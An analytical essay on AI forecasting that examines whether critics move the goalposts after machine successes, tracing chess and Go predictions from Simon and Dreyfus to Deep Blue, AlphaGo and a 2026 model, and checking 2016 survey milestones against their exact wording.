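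*Our tools redefine what it means to be us* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2025) did find a downgrade in three experiments with 920 people in China. In the first, 80 people read that robots such as ChatGPT had reached a remarkable level of agency, the capacity to think and act. Another 80 read that robots were still primitive, with the Roomba vacuum cleaner as an example, and 80 read nothing. All then rated seven abilities, including planning, communication and thought, on a scale from 1 (more essential for robots) to 7 (more essential for humans).

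| What participants read | Average rating of the seven abilities |
|---|---|
| Robots have high agency | 4.65 |
| Nothing | 5.01 |
| Robots have low agency | 5.20 |

The first group averaged 0.46 standard deviations lower than people who read nothing and 0.59 lower than people who read about primitive robots, both moderate effects. In the second experiment, with 350 people, reading about capable robots also made people feel that the line between humans and machines was blurring, and this feeling statistically explained a small part of the drop. In the third, with 330 people, directly manipulating that feeling had a weaker effect in the same direction (p = 0.034).

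The scale is a problem because each rating covers humans and robots together. People who have just learned that robots plan well may move planning toward the robot end because it now seems important for robots, even if they think it is just as important for humans as before. Xu and colleagues suggest that Santoro and Monin saw no downgrade because the shared attributes they used, such as computation and detecting sounds, had long seemed machine-like. That can be only part of the explanation, since Santoro and Monin's list also included language, logic and communication.

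*Large language models have divergent effects on self-perceptions of mind* (Jacobs, Pazhoohi and Kingstone, 2024) found that people considered mental attributes less unique to humans after exposure to language models. This suggests a different pattern from critics raising the standard, since the participants seem to have accepted that machines now shared some of these attributes instead of redefining them to exclude machines.

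The motive Tesler suspected therefore seems real, at least for some people and some questions. But the participants were members of the public, and nobody asked them to forecast anything or to say what a machine would have to do to count as intelligent. These experiments don't measure how often AI researchers or forecasters abandon a test they had accepted.

Researchers may play down AI for other reasons. In *The Dangers of Underclaiming* (2022), the computer scientist Samuel Bowman warned that people who study language software often understate what it can do, in many cases as a well-meant response to hype. In one of his examples, researchers kept citing a 2017 study, in which misleading sentences added to a passage fooled the reading systems of the time, as though it described current systems, which did much better. Such understatement can make an ability seem to have arrived later than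 it did, even when nobody has changed the definition.

### Checking the date of a standard

People may hold a machine to a stricter standard for at least three reasons. They may want to protect the idea that humans are special, which is the bias Tesler had in mind. They may have learned that the old test was a poor measure, as Niven and Kao did when they found that BERT was relying on words like "not". Or they may have held the stricter standard all along, as McCarthy did with chess. Only the first reason involves bias, and even a biased critic can be right that a test was too easy.

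Because nobody can observe critics' motives directly, it helps to check when the stricter standard was first published. If that was before the machine succeeded, the success cannot have prompted it. If it was afterwards, a critic who can point to a demonstrated fault in the old test has learned something, but the suspicion of bias is much stronger when there is no such fault to point to.

| Stricter standard | In print by | Success it is used against |
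|---|---|---|
| Do any work a human can do | 1960 (Simon's forecast) | Deep Blue, 1997 |
| Play chess without relying on brute force | 1989 (McCarthy) | Deep Blue, 1997 |
| Achieve goals in a wide range of environments | 2007 (Legg and Hutter) | Language models, 2026 |
| Learn new skills efficiently | 2019 (Chollet) | Language models, 2026 |

All four were published before the success they were used to judge. But the same standard may have been published after a different success. Chollet's paper came out three years after AlphaGo's win, so anyone who criticizes AlphaGo for not learning efficiently needs an earlier source for that standard.

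The first row also casts doubt on the common story that the concept of AGI was a product of rising standards. Béchard presents it this way and dates the term to 1997, the year of Deep Blue's win. The term may have been new then, but Simon's forecast was already 37 years old. Musser, in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* (2026), describes the researchers who took up the term as a small group trying to revive the ambition to build thinking machines when most of the field had grown wary of it.

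The check has two weaknesses. With enough critics, someone will have published almost any standard in advance, so an early date is weak evidence unless the standard was widely known or the forecaster in question shared it. Critics can also tighten a vague standard without rewording it. "A wide range of environments" could mean ten or ten thousand, and only a published threshold would rule out a critic quoting the 2007 definition while expecting more each year.

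Critics who hold to an earlier standard should also accept the result when a machine meets it. In September 2026 OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra took ARC-AGI-3, a later, interactive test in the series that began with Chollet's puzzles, in which the model has to work out the rules of an unfamiliar game by trying things. Huxiu's *事实上，AGI不会按照我们想象的方式到来* (2026) ("In fact, AGI will not arrive the way we imagine") reports that the test's makers had recorded how many actions about 500 people needed. The makers thought people might long remain better than AI at solving the games in few moves.

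Astra scored 98.55% with OpenAI's own software for managing the model's memory, and needed fewer actions than the median successful person on 96% of levels. It scored 62.71% with the test makers' standard software. Anyone who had named efficiency of action as the remaining difference should therefore count it as largely gone, at least when Astra runs on OpenAI's software. Chollet's 2019 definition also counts how much practice and built-in knowledge a system needed beforehand, which these scores do not measure.

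### Definitions that became easier

Definitions can also loosen, making an ability seem to arrive sooner than it did. When OpenAI released Astra on 3 September 2026, its president, Greg Brockman, welcomed the public to the age of AGI and said that for him personally it had arrived. Three days later Jensen Huang, the head of the chip maker Nvidia, also announced in a post that AGI had arrived. Huxiu points out that the same post mentioned how much Nvidia hardware had gone into training Astra and that another 400,000 chips were on their way. A few days earlier, Elon Musk had set a harder standard, the ability to do all purely digital work, which he predicted AI would meet by the end of 2027.

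OpenAI's charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". For several years, money depended on whether OpenAI had built such a system. Under an October 2025 agreement, OpenAI would pay Microsoft a share of its revenue until a panel of experts confirmed that AGI had arrived. In April 2026 the companies replaced this condition with a fixed end date of 2030, whatever the technology could do by then. So when Brockman spoke in September, no panel had to check whether he was using the term as the charter does.

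Quattrociocchi and colleagues think commercial incentives have helped to weaken the term "AGI", and they count economic definitions like the charter's among the weaker ones. Chen and colleagues say industry's standards are too high, because business leaders ask for things like perfect reliability, which nobody expects of an individual human. Whether an economic standard is too easy or too hard depends on what someone originally thought AGI meant.

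Musser found the same disagreement among people who have used the term for years. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, told Musser that many people now say AGI when they mean superhuman intelligence, which would raise the standard. He thinks generality is separate from level of ability, since a pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow and the first large language models were general but barely articulate. He and the computer scientist Peter Norvig had already announced in 2023 that AGI was here.

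Goertzel disagrees. He told Musser that Astra only does things he could do himself, but faster, and that it lacks a creative spark. He is unlikely to be motivated by a wish to keep humans special, because he has long expected machines to overtake people and calls the human level "an arbitrary point". Joscha Bach, another early AGI researcher, said that a truly intelligent system would not have to read the entire internet first.

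These differences can change a forecast's apparent error by decades. In the 2016 survey, the pooled forecast for machines doing every task better and more cheaply than human workers was about 2061. If AGI means the same thing and arrived in September 2026, that forecast was about 35 years too late. But the survey's wording already included "every task", "better" and "more cheaply" a decade before Astra. A model can be AGI as Agüera y Arcas or Chen and colleagues define it without meeting any of those conditions.

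## The view that forecasters meant the test but misjudged what it would take

McDermott meant chess itself and got the date wrong. Other forecasters may have misjudged a test because they believed that passing it would take some broader ability. People have believed this about chess, Go and the Winograd test, a set of puzzles about what pronouns refer to.

A bridging assumption, that passing a narrow test requires a broad ability, pushes the forecast date for the test toward the forecast date for the ability. Suppose that in 1997 someone is 90% sure that only a generally intelligent machine could beat a Go champion, and expects general intelligence to take a century. They leave a 10% chance that a specialized program could do it within twenty years, so they put the chance of a win by 2017 at about 10%. If a specialized program wins in 2016, they get a very poor Brier score of (0.1 − 1)²,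 or 0.81. Their forecast for general intelligence can stay roughly where it was, because the program won without it.

### Why chess seemed to need intelligence

The assumption about chess rested on a reasonable argument about computing power. *Mind over Machine* (Hoekenga, 2007) describes a 1950 article in which Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, compared two kinds of chess program. The first would examine every possible sequence of moves to a fixed depth. Looking three moves ahead for each player meant examining roughly a billion positions, which Shannon judged too slow to be practical. The second would use rules of thumb to pick out promising moves and examine only those, much as experienced players do.

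Research on human players made the second kind look like the only way to play really well. In 1938 the psychologist Adriaan de Groot asked players to think aloud and found that the best recognized the good moves and ignored the rest, examining no more possibilities than players just below them. If a machine had to do the same, building one would mean finding out how people recognize what matters, which would presumably be useful far beyond chess.

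Allen Newell, Cliff Shaw and Herbert Simon wrote in a 1958 paper on chess programs that anyone who devised a successful chess machine would seem to have reached the core of human intellectual activity. "Seem" is a hedge, but the paper clearly links success at chess to something much broader.

Simon had already predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, "unless the rules bar it from competition". Conversable Economist's *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived* (2020) quotes this from a talk published in 1958 under Simon's and Newell's names. The prediction was the first of four that Simon extrapolated from what computers could do by then. One designed small electric motors, one played "a pretty fair game of checkers", several played rudimentary chess, and one composed music.

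Deep Blue beat the champion in 1997, so F − R is 1967 − 1997, or −30 years. A bridging assumption can therefore make a forecast too optimistic as well as too cautious. It ties the test to the broad ability, so someone who thinks that ability is close will expect machines to pass the test soon too. In the same talk, Simon said that machines would handle as wide a range of problems as the human mind "in a visible future".

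### What Dreyfus claimed

Hubert Dreyfus was the best-known critic of these predictions, and people still disagree about what he predicted himself. In his RAND paper *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence*, Dreyfus (1965) compared Simon's forecast with the chess programs that existed. The program by Newell, Shaw and Simon had lost its last official game, in October 1960, to a ten-year-old novice in 35 moves. Two years before the forecast's deadline, Dreyfus wrote, "Still no chess program can play even amateur chess."

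The paper also explains why Dreyfus thought progress had stalled. A player first notices that something on the board looks promising, such as an undefended rook, and only then works through particular moves. Dreyfus called the second step "counting out" and thought computers could do only that step. He argued that the first step depends on a vague awareness of the whole board, and that no list of rules can capture this awareness.

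Dreyfus's example is the word "danger". Whether a chess piece is in danger depends on what defends it, who is ahead, whose attack is faster and whether a forced checkmate is coming, and some of these factors depend on which pieces are in danger. Dreyfus argued that a program would play crudely if it left out most of this and get stuck in a loop if it tried to include it all. People avoid this problem by making the idea only as precise as each decision requires.

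In January 1967 Mac Hack VI, a program by Richard Greenblatt of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), played in a weekend tournament at a Boston chess club, according to CASTAC's *MacHack VI*. Dreyfus played the program that year and lost. He described himself as a rank amateur in his later book, according to *The chess game "Hubert Dreyfus vs. Mac Hack Ⅵ" (1967) annotated* (2017). Computer scientists enjoyed the result. Papert's MIT memo *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus* (1968) has a section called "Computers Can't Play Chess" with a subsection called "Nor Can Dreyfus".

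Papert read Dreyfus as saying that chess programs could never get much further than they already had. Dreyfus rejected this reading for decades. "That wasn't a philosophical claim. That was a fact", he told Hoekenga, explaining that he had only listed what computers could not do at the time. *Hubert Dreyfus's views on artificial intelligence* provides some support for this. It describes a June 1966 magazine item that reported him as saying no computer could *yet* play a decent game.

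The 1965 paper supports each side in part. Its sentence about amateur chess describes the programs of the day, so Dreyfus's loss to a better program in 1967 does not make it false. But the paper also sorts intelligent activities into four areas and puts chess and Go in one that digital computers could handle "to only a small extent". Its summary predicts that significant developments there must await computers "of an entirely different sort". Deep Blue refuted that prediction, because it was an ordinary digital computer in the relevant sense.

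Dreyfus had nevertheless noticed a way around his own argument. He conceded that a machine could in principle calculate chess completely, so for chess the obstacle was practical. He also remarked in a footnote that programs without human-like rules of thumb had done at least as well as programs with them wherever anyone had compared the two. But he did not ask what would happen if computers became vastly faster. Papert asked what a computer with a million times the capacity could do, and complained that Dreyfus drew conclusions about all digital computers from the "puny machines" of the first decade.

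### Deep Blue

Garry Kasparov stated the strongest version of the assumption in 1989, after beating one of Deep Blue's predecessors. Hoekenga quotes him as saying that a computer able to beat the world champion could also read the best books, write the best plays and know everything about history, literature and people. "That's impossible", he added. If winning requires all those abilities and no computer can have them, then no computer can win, but the argument depends on whether winning does require them.

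Kasparov beat an early version of Deep Blue 4–2 in 1996. In the rematch, in May 1997, he won the first game and expected to keep winning by exploiting chess computers' lack of long-term planning. In the second game he offered a pawn he thought the machine would take. It continued its attack instead, and Kasparov resigned in a position that could have been a draw. The next three games were draws. He lost the sixth game after 19 moves, and with it the match.

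Deep Blue's 480 specialized chips examined an average of 200 million positions a second, so the billion positions that had deterred Shannon would take about five seconds. It evaluated positions on up to 8,000 features, most of which its programmers had set by hand with advice from grandmasters, and it had a library of 4,000 opening positions. It could do all this without being able to read a book. A fast enough machine could win by calculating far more than people can, even though Shannon and Dreyfus had been right that people do not play chess by calculating everything.

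Davis's *Retrospective Review of Godel, Escher, Bach*, written after the 1996 match, lists some questions Deep Blue could not answer, including whether a bishop now on a black square would ever stand on a white one, and what checkmate was. These examples help separate a failed bridging assumption from the AI effect. Someone who had believed that only an intelligent machine could win could respond to Deep Blue's win by calling it intelligent or by giving up the belief. There was independent evidence for giving up the belief, even though doing so looks like raising the standard, because Deep Blue had passed the test while visibly lacking the abilities that were supposed to come with it.

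The computer engineer Daniel Hillis reacted in much this way in *Newsweek*, writing that being the best at chess turned out not to be "such a definitive element of being human after all". He still expected people to gradually build intelligent and even conscious machines.

By then most specialists had dropped the assumption, so the win did not surprise them. *Making Computer Chess More Scientific*, McCarthy's 1989 draft, had predicted it within ten years. *ComputerChess History*, written before Kasparov lost, says that fast hardware and sophisticated software made his defeat inevitable, though it might take a few more years. Whether Deep Blue counts as early depends on which forecast is used. Its win came 30 years after Simon's date and about when computer-chess researchers of the 1990s expected it, but much earlier than people who agreed with Kasparov thought possible.

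### Hofstadter's prediction and what he said later

Douglas Hofstadter's 1979 book *Gödel, Escher, Bach* contains the clearest bridging assumption about chess. It offers the "speculation" that no chess program will be able to beat everyone. Some programs may be able to, Hofstadter wrote, but "they will not be exclusively chess players". They would be generally intelligent and as temperamental as people. They might turn down a game because they were bored with chess and wanted to talk about poetry.

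Hofstadter gave no date, so the equation has no F. He wrongly predicted what kind of program would win. Davis judged the prediction "thoroughly disproved" in 1996, because a program built on very narrow principles could already beat almost anyone.

Davis still thought Hofstadter was right in a deeper sense. The book's larger theme is the ability to step outside a system and think about it from a higher level. Davis credited this ability with Kasparov's 1996 victory, since Kasparov had worked out where the machine was weak. A year later Kasparov tried the same thing and lost. Davis had said in advance that a stronger program would not affect the essential point, that a reasoner who can abstract is far more creative and adaptable than one who cannot. That may well be true, but the claim is no longer about who wins at chess.

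Hofstadter's later remarks are mixed. In 2013 he dismissed the win, saying, "Deep Blue plays very good chess—so what?" According to Longreads' *The Man Who Would Teach Machines to Think*, he complained that it showed nothing about how people play or how Kasparov understands a board. In Quartz's *Q&A*, at 72 and after AlphaGo's victories, he still described AI as far from intelligent.

By 2023 Hofstadter had changed his mind about how close the broad ability was. In an interview transcribed in *Douglas Hofstadter Changes His Mind on Deep Learning & A.I. Risk* (2023), he recalled once thinking that machines would take hundreds of years to come anywhere near a human mind. Then goals he had thought unreachable "started toppling". He named Deep Blue and the Go programs, followed by translation, sensible answers to hard questions, and poetry. He said that some of his core beliefs were collapsing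 and that machines might eclipse humans soon. Part of him thought "soon" meant five years, and part of him thought twenty. According to the transcript's introduction, he had been saying similar things in private since at least 2014.

Together, Hofstadter's two beliefs implied that an unbeatable chess program was centuries away, but it took 18 years. When the assumption linking chess to human-like intelligence failed in 1997, he could still keep his long timetable for such intelligence, and his public comments suggest that he did for many years. He gave up the timetable because of a series of results, above all from language models. His memory of his expectations is weaker evidence than the book, because he was looking back over more than forty years and Deep Blue may have seemed more important to him by then than it did at the time.

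### From chess to Go

Eleven weeks after Kasparov's defeat, the New York Times' *To Test a Powerful Computer, Play an Ancient Game* (1997) quoted Piet Hut, an astrophysicist and Go enthusiast, who made a similar assumption about Go: "It may be a hundred years before a computer beats humans at Go". He added that it might take even longer. His reason was that a reasonably intelligent person could learn the game and beat every existing program within a few months.

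In the next paragraph, the reporter writes that a machine's victory over a human champion would show that AI is "truly beginning to become as good as the real thing". The sentence has no quotation marks and isn't attributed to anyone, so the claim is the reporter's own.

According to the article, Deep Blue's method would not work for Go. A chess player has about 35 legal moves and a Go player about 200, so four moves lead to roughly 1.5 million positions in chess and 1.6 billion in Go. Even after discarding unpromising lines, a computer as fast as Deep Blue would need a year and a half to look 14 moves ahead in Go. It would then have no good way to judge the resulting positions, because Go has no king and its pieces have no fixed values. David Fotland, who wrote one of the strongest programs, called brute-force search "completely and utterly worthless for Go" and said a program had to "play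 smart like a person".

Fotland still thought so five years later. In The New York Times' *In an Ancient Game, Computing's Future* (2002), he said that a strong Go program would teach researchers more about making computers think like people than a strong chess program would. The newspaper's story put the challenge of Go at "the core of artificial intelligence", according to a passage that mykej posted to a discussion site in *NYT Story On Go Programs And AI*. Newell, Shaw and Simon had described chess in similar words 44 years earlier.

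Programs improved sooner than Hut's comment suggested. Ten years after Deep Blue's win, Scientific American's *Silicon Smackdown* reported a new algorithm that could take on strong human players. But in 2014, Hot Air's *The mystery of Go, the ancient game that computers still can't win* still described expert-level Go as one of AI's "greatest unsolved riddles". Rémi Coulom, who wrote the program Crazy Stone, guessed that year that a win without a handicap was perhaps ten years away, though he said he did not like making predictions. Hassabis has since recalled that many experts gave the same figure.

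AlphaGo then won three contests in under two years, according to Wikipedia's *Computer Go*. It beat Fan Hui, the European champion, 5–0 in October 2015. In March 2016 it beat Lee Sedol 4–1, and in May 2017 it beat Ke Jie, then ranked first in the world. A version announced in October 2017 had learned entirely by playing against itself.

AlphaGo combined search with neural networks that had learned to pick out promising moves and judge positions, rather than relying on brute force alone. The 1997 article was therefore right that a Go program would need to recognize subtle patterns, an ability it called part of the "hallmark of human intelligence". The mistake was to think that a machine with this ability would also have much of the rest of human intelligence. AlphaGo could only play Go, and people later found ways to beat some very strong Go programs.

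### Go under two readings

How early AlphaGo was depends on what the forecaster meant by a Go victory. Hut's guess gives a date of 2097, if "may be a hundred years" is treated as a median, and Coulom's gives 2024. Measured from the 2016 match with Lee, AlphaGo appears 81 years early by Hut's guess and 8 years early by Coulom's. Using the Fan or Ke match instead would change these figures by only a year.

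If forecasters meant beating the champion, C is also 2016, there is no definitional gap, and all of that earliness is real. If they meant general intelligence, C depends on when it arrived, which people still dispute. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig dated it to 2023 and Brockman to September 2026, while Goertzel does not think it has arrived.

| Meaning of a Go victory | C | Definitional gap (C − R) | Real earliness, Hut's guess | Real earliness, Coulom's guess |
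|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beats the champion | 2016 | 0 years | 81 years | 8 years |
| General intelligence, dated to 2023 | 2023 | 7 years | 74 years | 1 year |
| General intelligence, dated to 2026 | 2026 | 10 years | 71 years | −2 years |
| General intelligence, still missing at the end of 2026 | after 2026 | over 10 years | under 71 years | below −2 years |

Hut's guess is so late that it would be too cautious on any of these dates for C. If general intelligence has not yet arrived, his guess could escape that verdict only if general intelligence is still missing after 2097. The verdict on Coulom's guess depends much more on the date chosen. His guess was eight years too cautious about Go, but as a forecast of general intelligence it was at least two years too optimistic unless one accepts the 2023 date.

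The first row is the right one for both Hut's and Coulom's forecasts. Hut spoke of a computer that "beats humans at Go", and Coulom spoke of a win without a handicap. Applying the other rows would turn their forecasts about a board game into forecasts about general intelligence, which neither of them made. The 2016 survey avoided some of this confusion with a question about a program that had practised only as much as a human champion.

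### Whether later readers supplied the assumption

Once a machine has won without being intelligent, a writer can easily explain an old forecast by saying the forecaster must have thought winning required intelligence, even if the forecaster never assumed that. The written record shows which forecasters actually said that winning required it.

| Who and when | Date given for the test | Broader ability tied to the test |
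|---|---|---|
| Simon and Newell, 1957–58 | Chess by 1967 | Core of human intellectual activity (paper with Shaw) |
| Dreyfus, 1965 | None | Human awareness of the whole board and tolerance of ambiguity |
| Hofstadter, 1979 | None | General intelligence |
| Kasparov, 1989 | None | Reading, writing plays, knowledge of people |
| Hut, 1997 | Go in about 2097 | None in the quoted remarks |
| New York Times reporter, 1997 | None | AI nearly "as good as the real thing" |
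| Coulom, 2014 | Go in about 2024 | None |

Hofstadter and Kasparov stated the bridging assumption outright before Deep Blue won, so it was not invented afterwards, but neither gave a date. Hut and Coulom gave dates that turned out to be too late, but did not mention any broader ability. Only Simon and Newell both stated the assumption and gave a date, which was 30 years too early. So none of these texts shows the assumption leading to a date that was too late.

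The closest thing to it is the 1997 article, where Hut's hundred-year forecast appears a few lines from the reporter's comment on what a victory would mean. A reader could easily merge the two into one forecast. Hut may have agreed with the reporter, but the reason he gave was the weakness of existing programs, and someone who thought of Go as just a very hard game could have made the same guess.

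Later accounts have changed other predictions in small but important ways. *Douglas Hofstadter*, a page of excerpts from the blog Astral Codex Ten, gives a good statement of the view that AI keeps surprising people with how much it can do without being generally intelligent. It then says Hofstadter predicted that any AI able to beat "a grandmaster" would be able to find chess boring. He wrote "anyone", which is a harder test, and programs had beaten individual grandmasters years before Deep Blue beat Kasparov. The Wilson Quarterly's *Blues for Deep Blue* credits Dreyfus with saying that formidable chess computers would forever remain science fiction. His 1965 paper, at least, left room for a different kind of computer.

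*citation needed for your prediction about chess* (Rapaport and Simon, 1998) is an email exchange about the source of the ten-year chess forecast, which Rapaport wanted to cite in a paper about the Turing test. Simon replied that the predictions "had nothing to do with the Turing Test". He called them "a highly successful exercise in futurology" and said he would make them again for the same reasons. He was entitled to reject the link to that particular test. But in the 1957 talk, the predictions followed an announcement that there were now machines "that think, that learn and that create", so readers have some basis for taking the chess forecast as part of a larger claim about intelligence.

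Coulom's error can be explained without a bridging assumption. Shortly before AlphaGo, his program had lost an even match to Franz-Jozef Dickhut, an amateur, and no stronger player had ever agreed to a serious contest with a machine on equal terms. Ten years was a sensible estimate for the methods he was using, but DeepMind used better ones.

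## Survey milestones checked against their written wording

Hut and Coulom each gave a forecast in a sentence or two, without saying exactly what would count. The 2016 survey of machine learning researchers is better evidence, because everyone who gave a date had first read a description of the task.

### The survey's 32 tasks

Grace and colleagues wrote to the 1,634 researchers who had published at two leading conferences in 2015, and 352 replied in May and June 2016. The survey covered 32 narrow tasks, from folding laundry to writing a bestseller. Each person saw four, chosen at random, so 24 to 52 people answered for each task. Because some gave dates and others gave probabilities, the median for one version of a question can come from only about a dozen people.

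Respondents estimated when a task would be "feasible", which in this survey meant that a leading laboratory could do it within a year if it tried. A task may therefore have been feasible for up to a year before anyone publicly did it.

### Atari

One task was to "outperform professional game testers on all Atari games using no game-specific knowledge". In March 2020, *Agent57* (Badia, Piot and colleagues, 2020) described a DeepMind program that beat the standard human score on all 57 games in the usual Atari benchmark. Two of the best earlier programs had managed 51 and 52, and often learned nothing in the games they failed. In Skiing, for example, each missed gate adds five seconds, but the program gets its score only at the end of the run and must learn which moves lowered it. In Montezuma's Revenge, it may need hundreds of actions to earn its first points. Agent57 learns a range of playing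 styles, some that mostly explore and some that mostly go for points. A controller then favours the styles that have been scoring well.

The first phrase to check is "professional game testers". Researchers convert Atari scores to a human scale:

human-normalized score = 100% × (program − random play) / (human − random play)

The human baseline is a professional tester who worked for DeepMind, at least for the 49 games in the original comparison, according to Brundage's *Review of my 2017 Forecasts* (2018). Agent57 scored above 100% on every game, so it meets the milestone. But the testers were far below the best players. *Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Really Superhuman on Atari?* (2019) put the world records on the same scale and found a median of about 4,400%. If random play earns nothing and the tester earns 1,000 points, a record at that level is 44,000 points. *A Review for Deep Reinforcement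 Learning in Atari* (2021) concludes that such programs are still far from superhuman, and Badia and colleagues concede that the standard score may understate what people can do. These are good reasons not to call Agent57 superhuman, but they do not affect the survey item, which named testers.

Agent57 also meets the condition about game-specific knowledge. It used the same settings for every game, though researchers trained a separate copy on each one. The wording allows this because it limits only what the developers tell the program about a game, though some readers may have imagined a single program that could play every game.

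The wording also sets no limit on practice, and Agent57 needed a lot of it. *Human-level Atari 200x faster* (2022) lists Agent57's scores after 90 billion frames of play, about 47 years at the console's 60 frames a second. A separate survey item asked when a program would beat human novices at half of all Atari games after 20 minutes of practice. The median forecast for that item was 2021, five years earlier than the forecast for the all-games item, but the all-games result came first. Patrick Levermore (2023), who scored the whole list for the research group Rethink Priorities, still marked the 20-minute item as unmet in February 2023. This fits Chollet's point that developers can raise a program's skill by giving it more practice.

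The hardest phrase is "all Atari games", because there are hundreds of them. The benchmark's designers picked 50 of its games at random from 123 suitable ones, so success on the whole benchmark is good but not conclusive evidence about the rest. Even a perfect result on a random sample of that size is compatible with failure on about one game in twenty, and developers had spent years improving their programs on these particular games. But a laboratory would have had up to a year to work on any games its program still failed, so the task was probably feasible by March 2020.

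Scorers disagree about whether this Atari milestone was met. Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues (2022), in *Forecasting AI Progress*, count it as met by Agent57, while Levermore marks it as unmet. The blogger Scott Alexander also marks it as unmet in *Through a Glass Darkly*, but his table describes the task as beating "the best human Atari players", which is much harder than the task respondents read.

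### Three dates from the same answers

As with the Go item, the forecast date for Atari depends on the method used to combine the survey answers. AI Impacts reports a plain median of ten years for a 50% chance, which gives 2026. Grace and colleagues' pooled curve reaches 50% after 8.8 years, in 2025. Zhang and colleagues reanalysed the same survey and got late 2033.

| Task | Plain median | Grace and colleagues' pooled curve | Zhang and colleagues' curve |
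|---|---|---|---|
| Atari | 2026 | 2025 | late 2033 |
| Poker | 2019 | 2020 | mid-2021 |
| Angry Birds | 2020 | 2019 | 2020 |

Zhang and colleagues fitted a curve with two parameters, shape and scale, to each person's answers. They then took the median of each parameter separately and drew one curve from the two medians. They chose this method because extreme answers affect it less and there is some evidence that it gives more accurate forecasts. But the result can differ a lot from what a typical respondent thinks.

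Suppose three people's curves have shapes of 5, 5 and 1 and scales of 1, 4 and 4. The average wait on such a curve is shape times scale, so they expect 5, 20 and 4 years. The median of those waits is 5 years, but a curve with the median shape (5) and median scale (4) has an average wait of 20 years.

Agent57 therefore came about 5 years earlier than forecast by one method and more than 13 years earlier by another. Zhang and colleagues also surveyed researchers in late 2019, about half a year before the announcement, and the combined forecast was still 2024. The Atari milestone arrived earlier than all these forecasts, and Agent57 did what its wording required unless "all" means every Atari game.

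### Poker

The survey asked when AI would "play poker well enough to win the World Series of Poker". In July 2019, Carnegie Mellon University and Facebook announced Pluribus, a program for six-player no-limit Texas hold'em, the most popular form of the game. According to Carnegie Mellon University's *Carnegie Mellon and Facebook AI Beats Professionals in Six-Player Poker* (2019), Chris Ferguson, who had won six World Series events, and Darren Elias, another champion, each lost to five copies of the program over 5,000 hands.

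Another experiment involved 13 professionals. Discover's *An AI Bot Just Beat Poker Pros In Six-Player Texas Hold’em* reports that Pluribus won an average of 4.8 big blinds per hundred hands (a big blind is the larger of the two forced bets). That is a very high rate against players of this standard.

In *Superhuman AI for multiplayer poker*, Brown and Sandholm claim superiority for Pluribus only in six-player no-limit hold'em. The World Series of Poker is a set of tournaments in several forms of the game. Its main event is also no-limit hold'em, but it has more players at a table and continues until one person has all the chips. Pluribus therefore did less than a strict reading of the milestone requires. The difference is probably small, because "well enough to win" refers to skill, and luck matters so much in a single tournament that winning one would prove little.

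Pluribus was on time by the plain median and two years early by Zhang and colleagues' curve. Tuomas Sandholm, one of its creators, was much more surprised than the survey respondents would have been, and by his expectation it was decades early. He had already helped build a program that beat four professionals at two-player poker in 2017, but Scientific American's *Humans Fold* quotes him as saying of the six-player result, "I never would have imagined we would reach this in my lifetime".

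### StarCraft

The StarCraft question was when AI would beat the best human players of StarCraft II, a strategy game, at least half the time, "given a video of the screen". In the table that Grace and colleagues published, the description breaks off after "at least 50", so most of that condition is missing. AI Impacts gives it in full.

DeepMind's AlphaStar came close in 2019. Smithsonian Magazine reports that an early version beat the professional Grzegorz Komincz five times in a row, then lost a public match to him. By October, AlphaStar ranked above 99.8% of active players on the official server, according to DeepMind (2019). Rock Paper Shotgun put it in the top 0.15% of about 90,000 players in the European region, so more than a hundred people there could have been at its level or above. The site also noted that AlphaStar could not beat the very best players.

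AlphaStar's input also fell short of the survey wording. Zhang and colleagues describe it as video, but the game's own software gave the program data about the units in view, so AlphaStar did not have to recognize them on a screen. Its test was harder than the survey's in one respect, because DeepMind limited how fast it could act and the survey wording contains no such limit. DeepMind did this so that AlphaStar would not win through inhuman speed.

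The plain median for this task was 2021. If AlphaStar counts, the milestone came more than a year early. Levermore judged that the full wording was still unmet in February 2023, so by that standard the milestone was more than a year late. A well-funded laboratory might have been able to meet the full wording within a year by removing the speed limit and adding image recognition, but no one has shown that it could.

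### Go with human amounts of practice

The survey went out two months after AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, so its Go item was harder: repeating that feat with only as much practice as a human gets. Respondents who were asked for probabilities at fixed dates gave this a median chance of 10% by 2026 and 25% by 2036.

Levermore and Alexander both counted the Go item as unmet in 2023. So for anyone who forecast a champion-level Go program and meant one that learned about as fast as a person, AlphaGo's win came nearly seven years or more too early to count. When Grace repeated the survey in 2022 with the same wording, the median forecast for the item had moved from about 2025 to 2032.

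### Angry Birds, and a change of definition

Respondents expected Angry Birds to be one of the first tasks AI would master. The item required a program that plays new levels better than the best human players, and the median respondent gave it a 50% chance by 2020 and a 90% chance by 2022. It was still unmet in early 2023. According to Alexander, it was the only one of the 32 items to miss its 90% date.

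Low interest in the game's yearly competition may explain this. Zhang and colleagues note that university teams with modest computing power had won it most years and that no large laboratory had seriously tried. The organizers instead thought that deep learning suits the game poorly. If low interest is the explanation, the forecast could have been correct.

Zhang and colleagues avoided this problem in their 2019 survey by asking when each milestone would be "achieved and made public", a stricter condition that is also easier to check. The forecast dates still moved earlier for 13 of the 18 milestones they carried over from 2016, which suggests that researchers had become more optimistic.

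However, other changes in wording may explain some of the movement. The 2016 item on building any LEGO set required "non-specialized" robotics hardware, but the 2019 version allowed specialized hardware, so an earlier date for that item is weak evidence of optimism. The essay item became harder, changing from a high-school essay to a ten-page essay for a college class.

### Language and code

The tasks that AI achieved early were mostly language tasks. Alexander compared the year each task was achieved with its median forecast from 2016 and found six that came early: transcribing speech, writing simple Python code, answering two kinds of difficult question, explaining a program's moves in a game, and turning a video of a scene into a new one from a different angle. The median forecast for all six was 2026, and Alexander dates their arrival to 2021 or 2022.

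Some of these milestones look less clear when one reads the whole item. Levermore counted the Python task as met. The task was to write code for a sorting method such as quicksort, given only a definition of a sorted list and some examples of quicksort at work. Language models learn from public code, which includes many copies of quicksort. A model that reproduces the method passes if "given only" covers just the request, but if it also covers the training data, the model has done something much easier than the task.

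The item on explaining moves has the opposite weakness, because its wording is easy to satisfy. For any computer game that a machine can play well, the explanation of the machine's moves has to *feel* concise and complete to a layman. A language model could meet that standard with a plausible story about another program's move, without any information about how that program chose it. A researcher who gave a date for this item may well have meant a true explanation.

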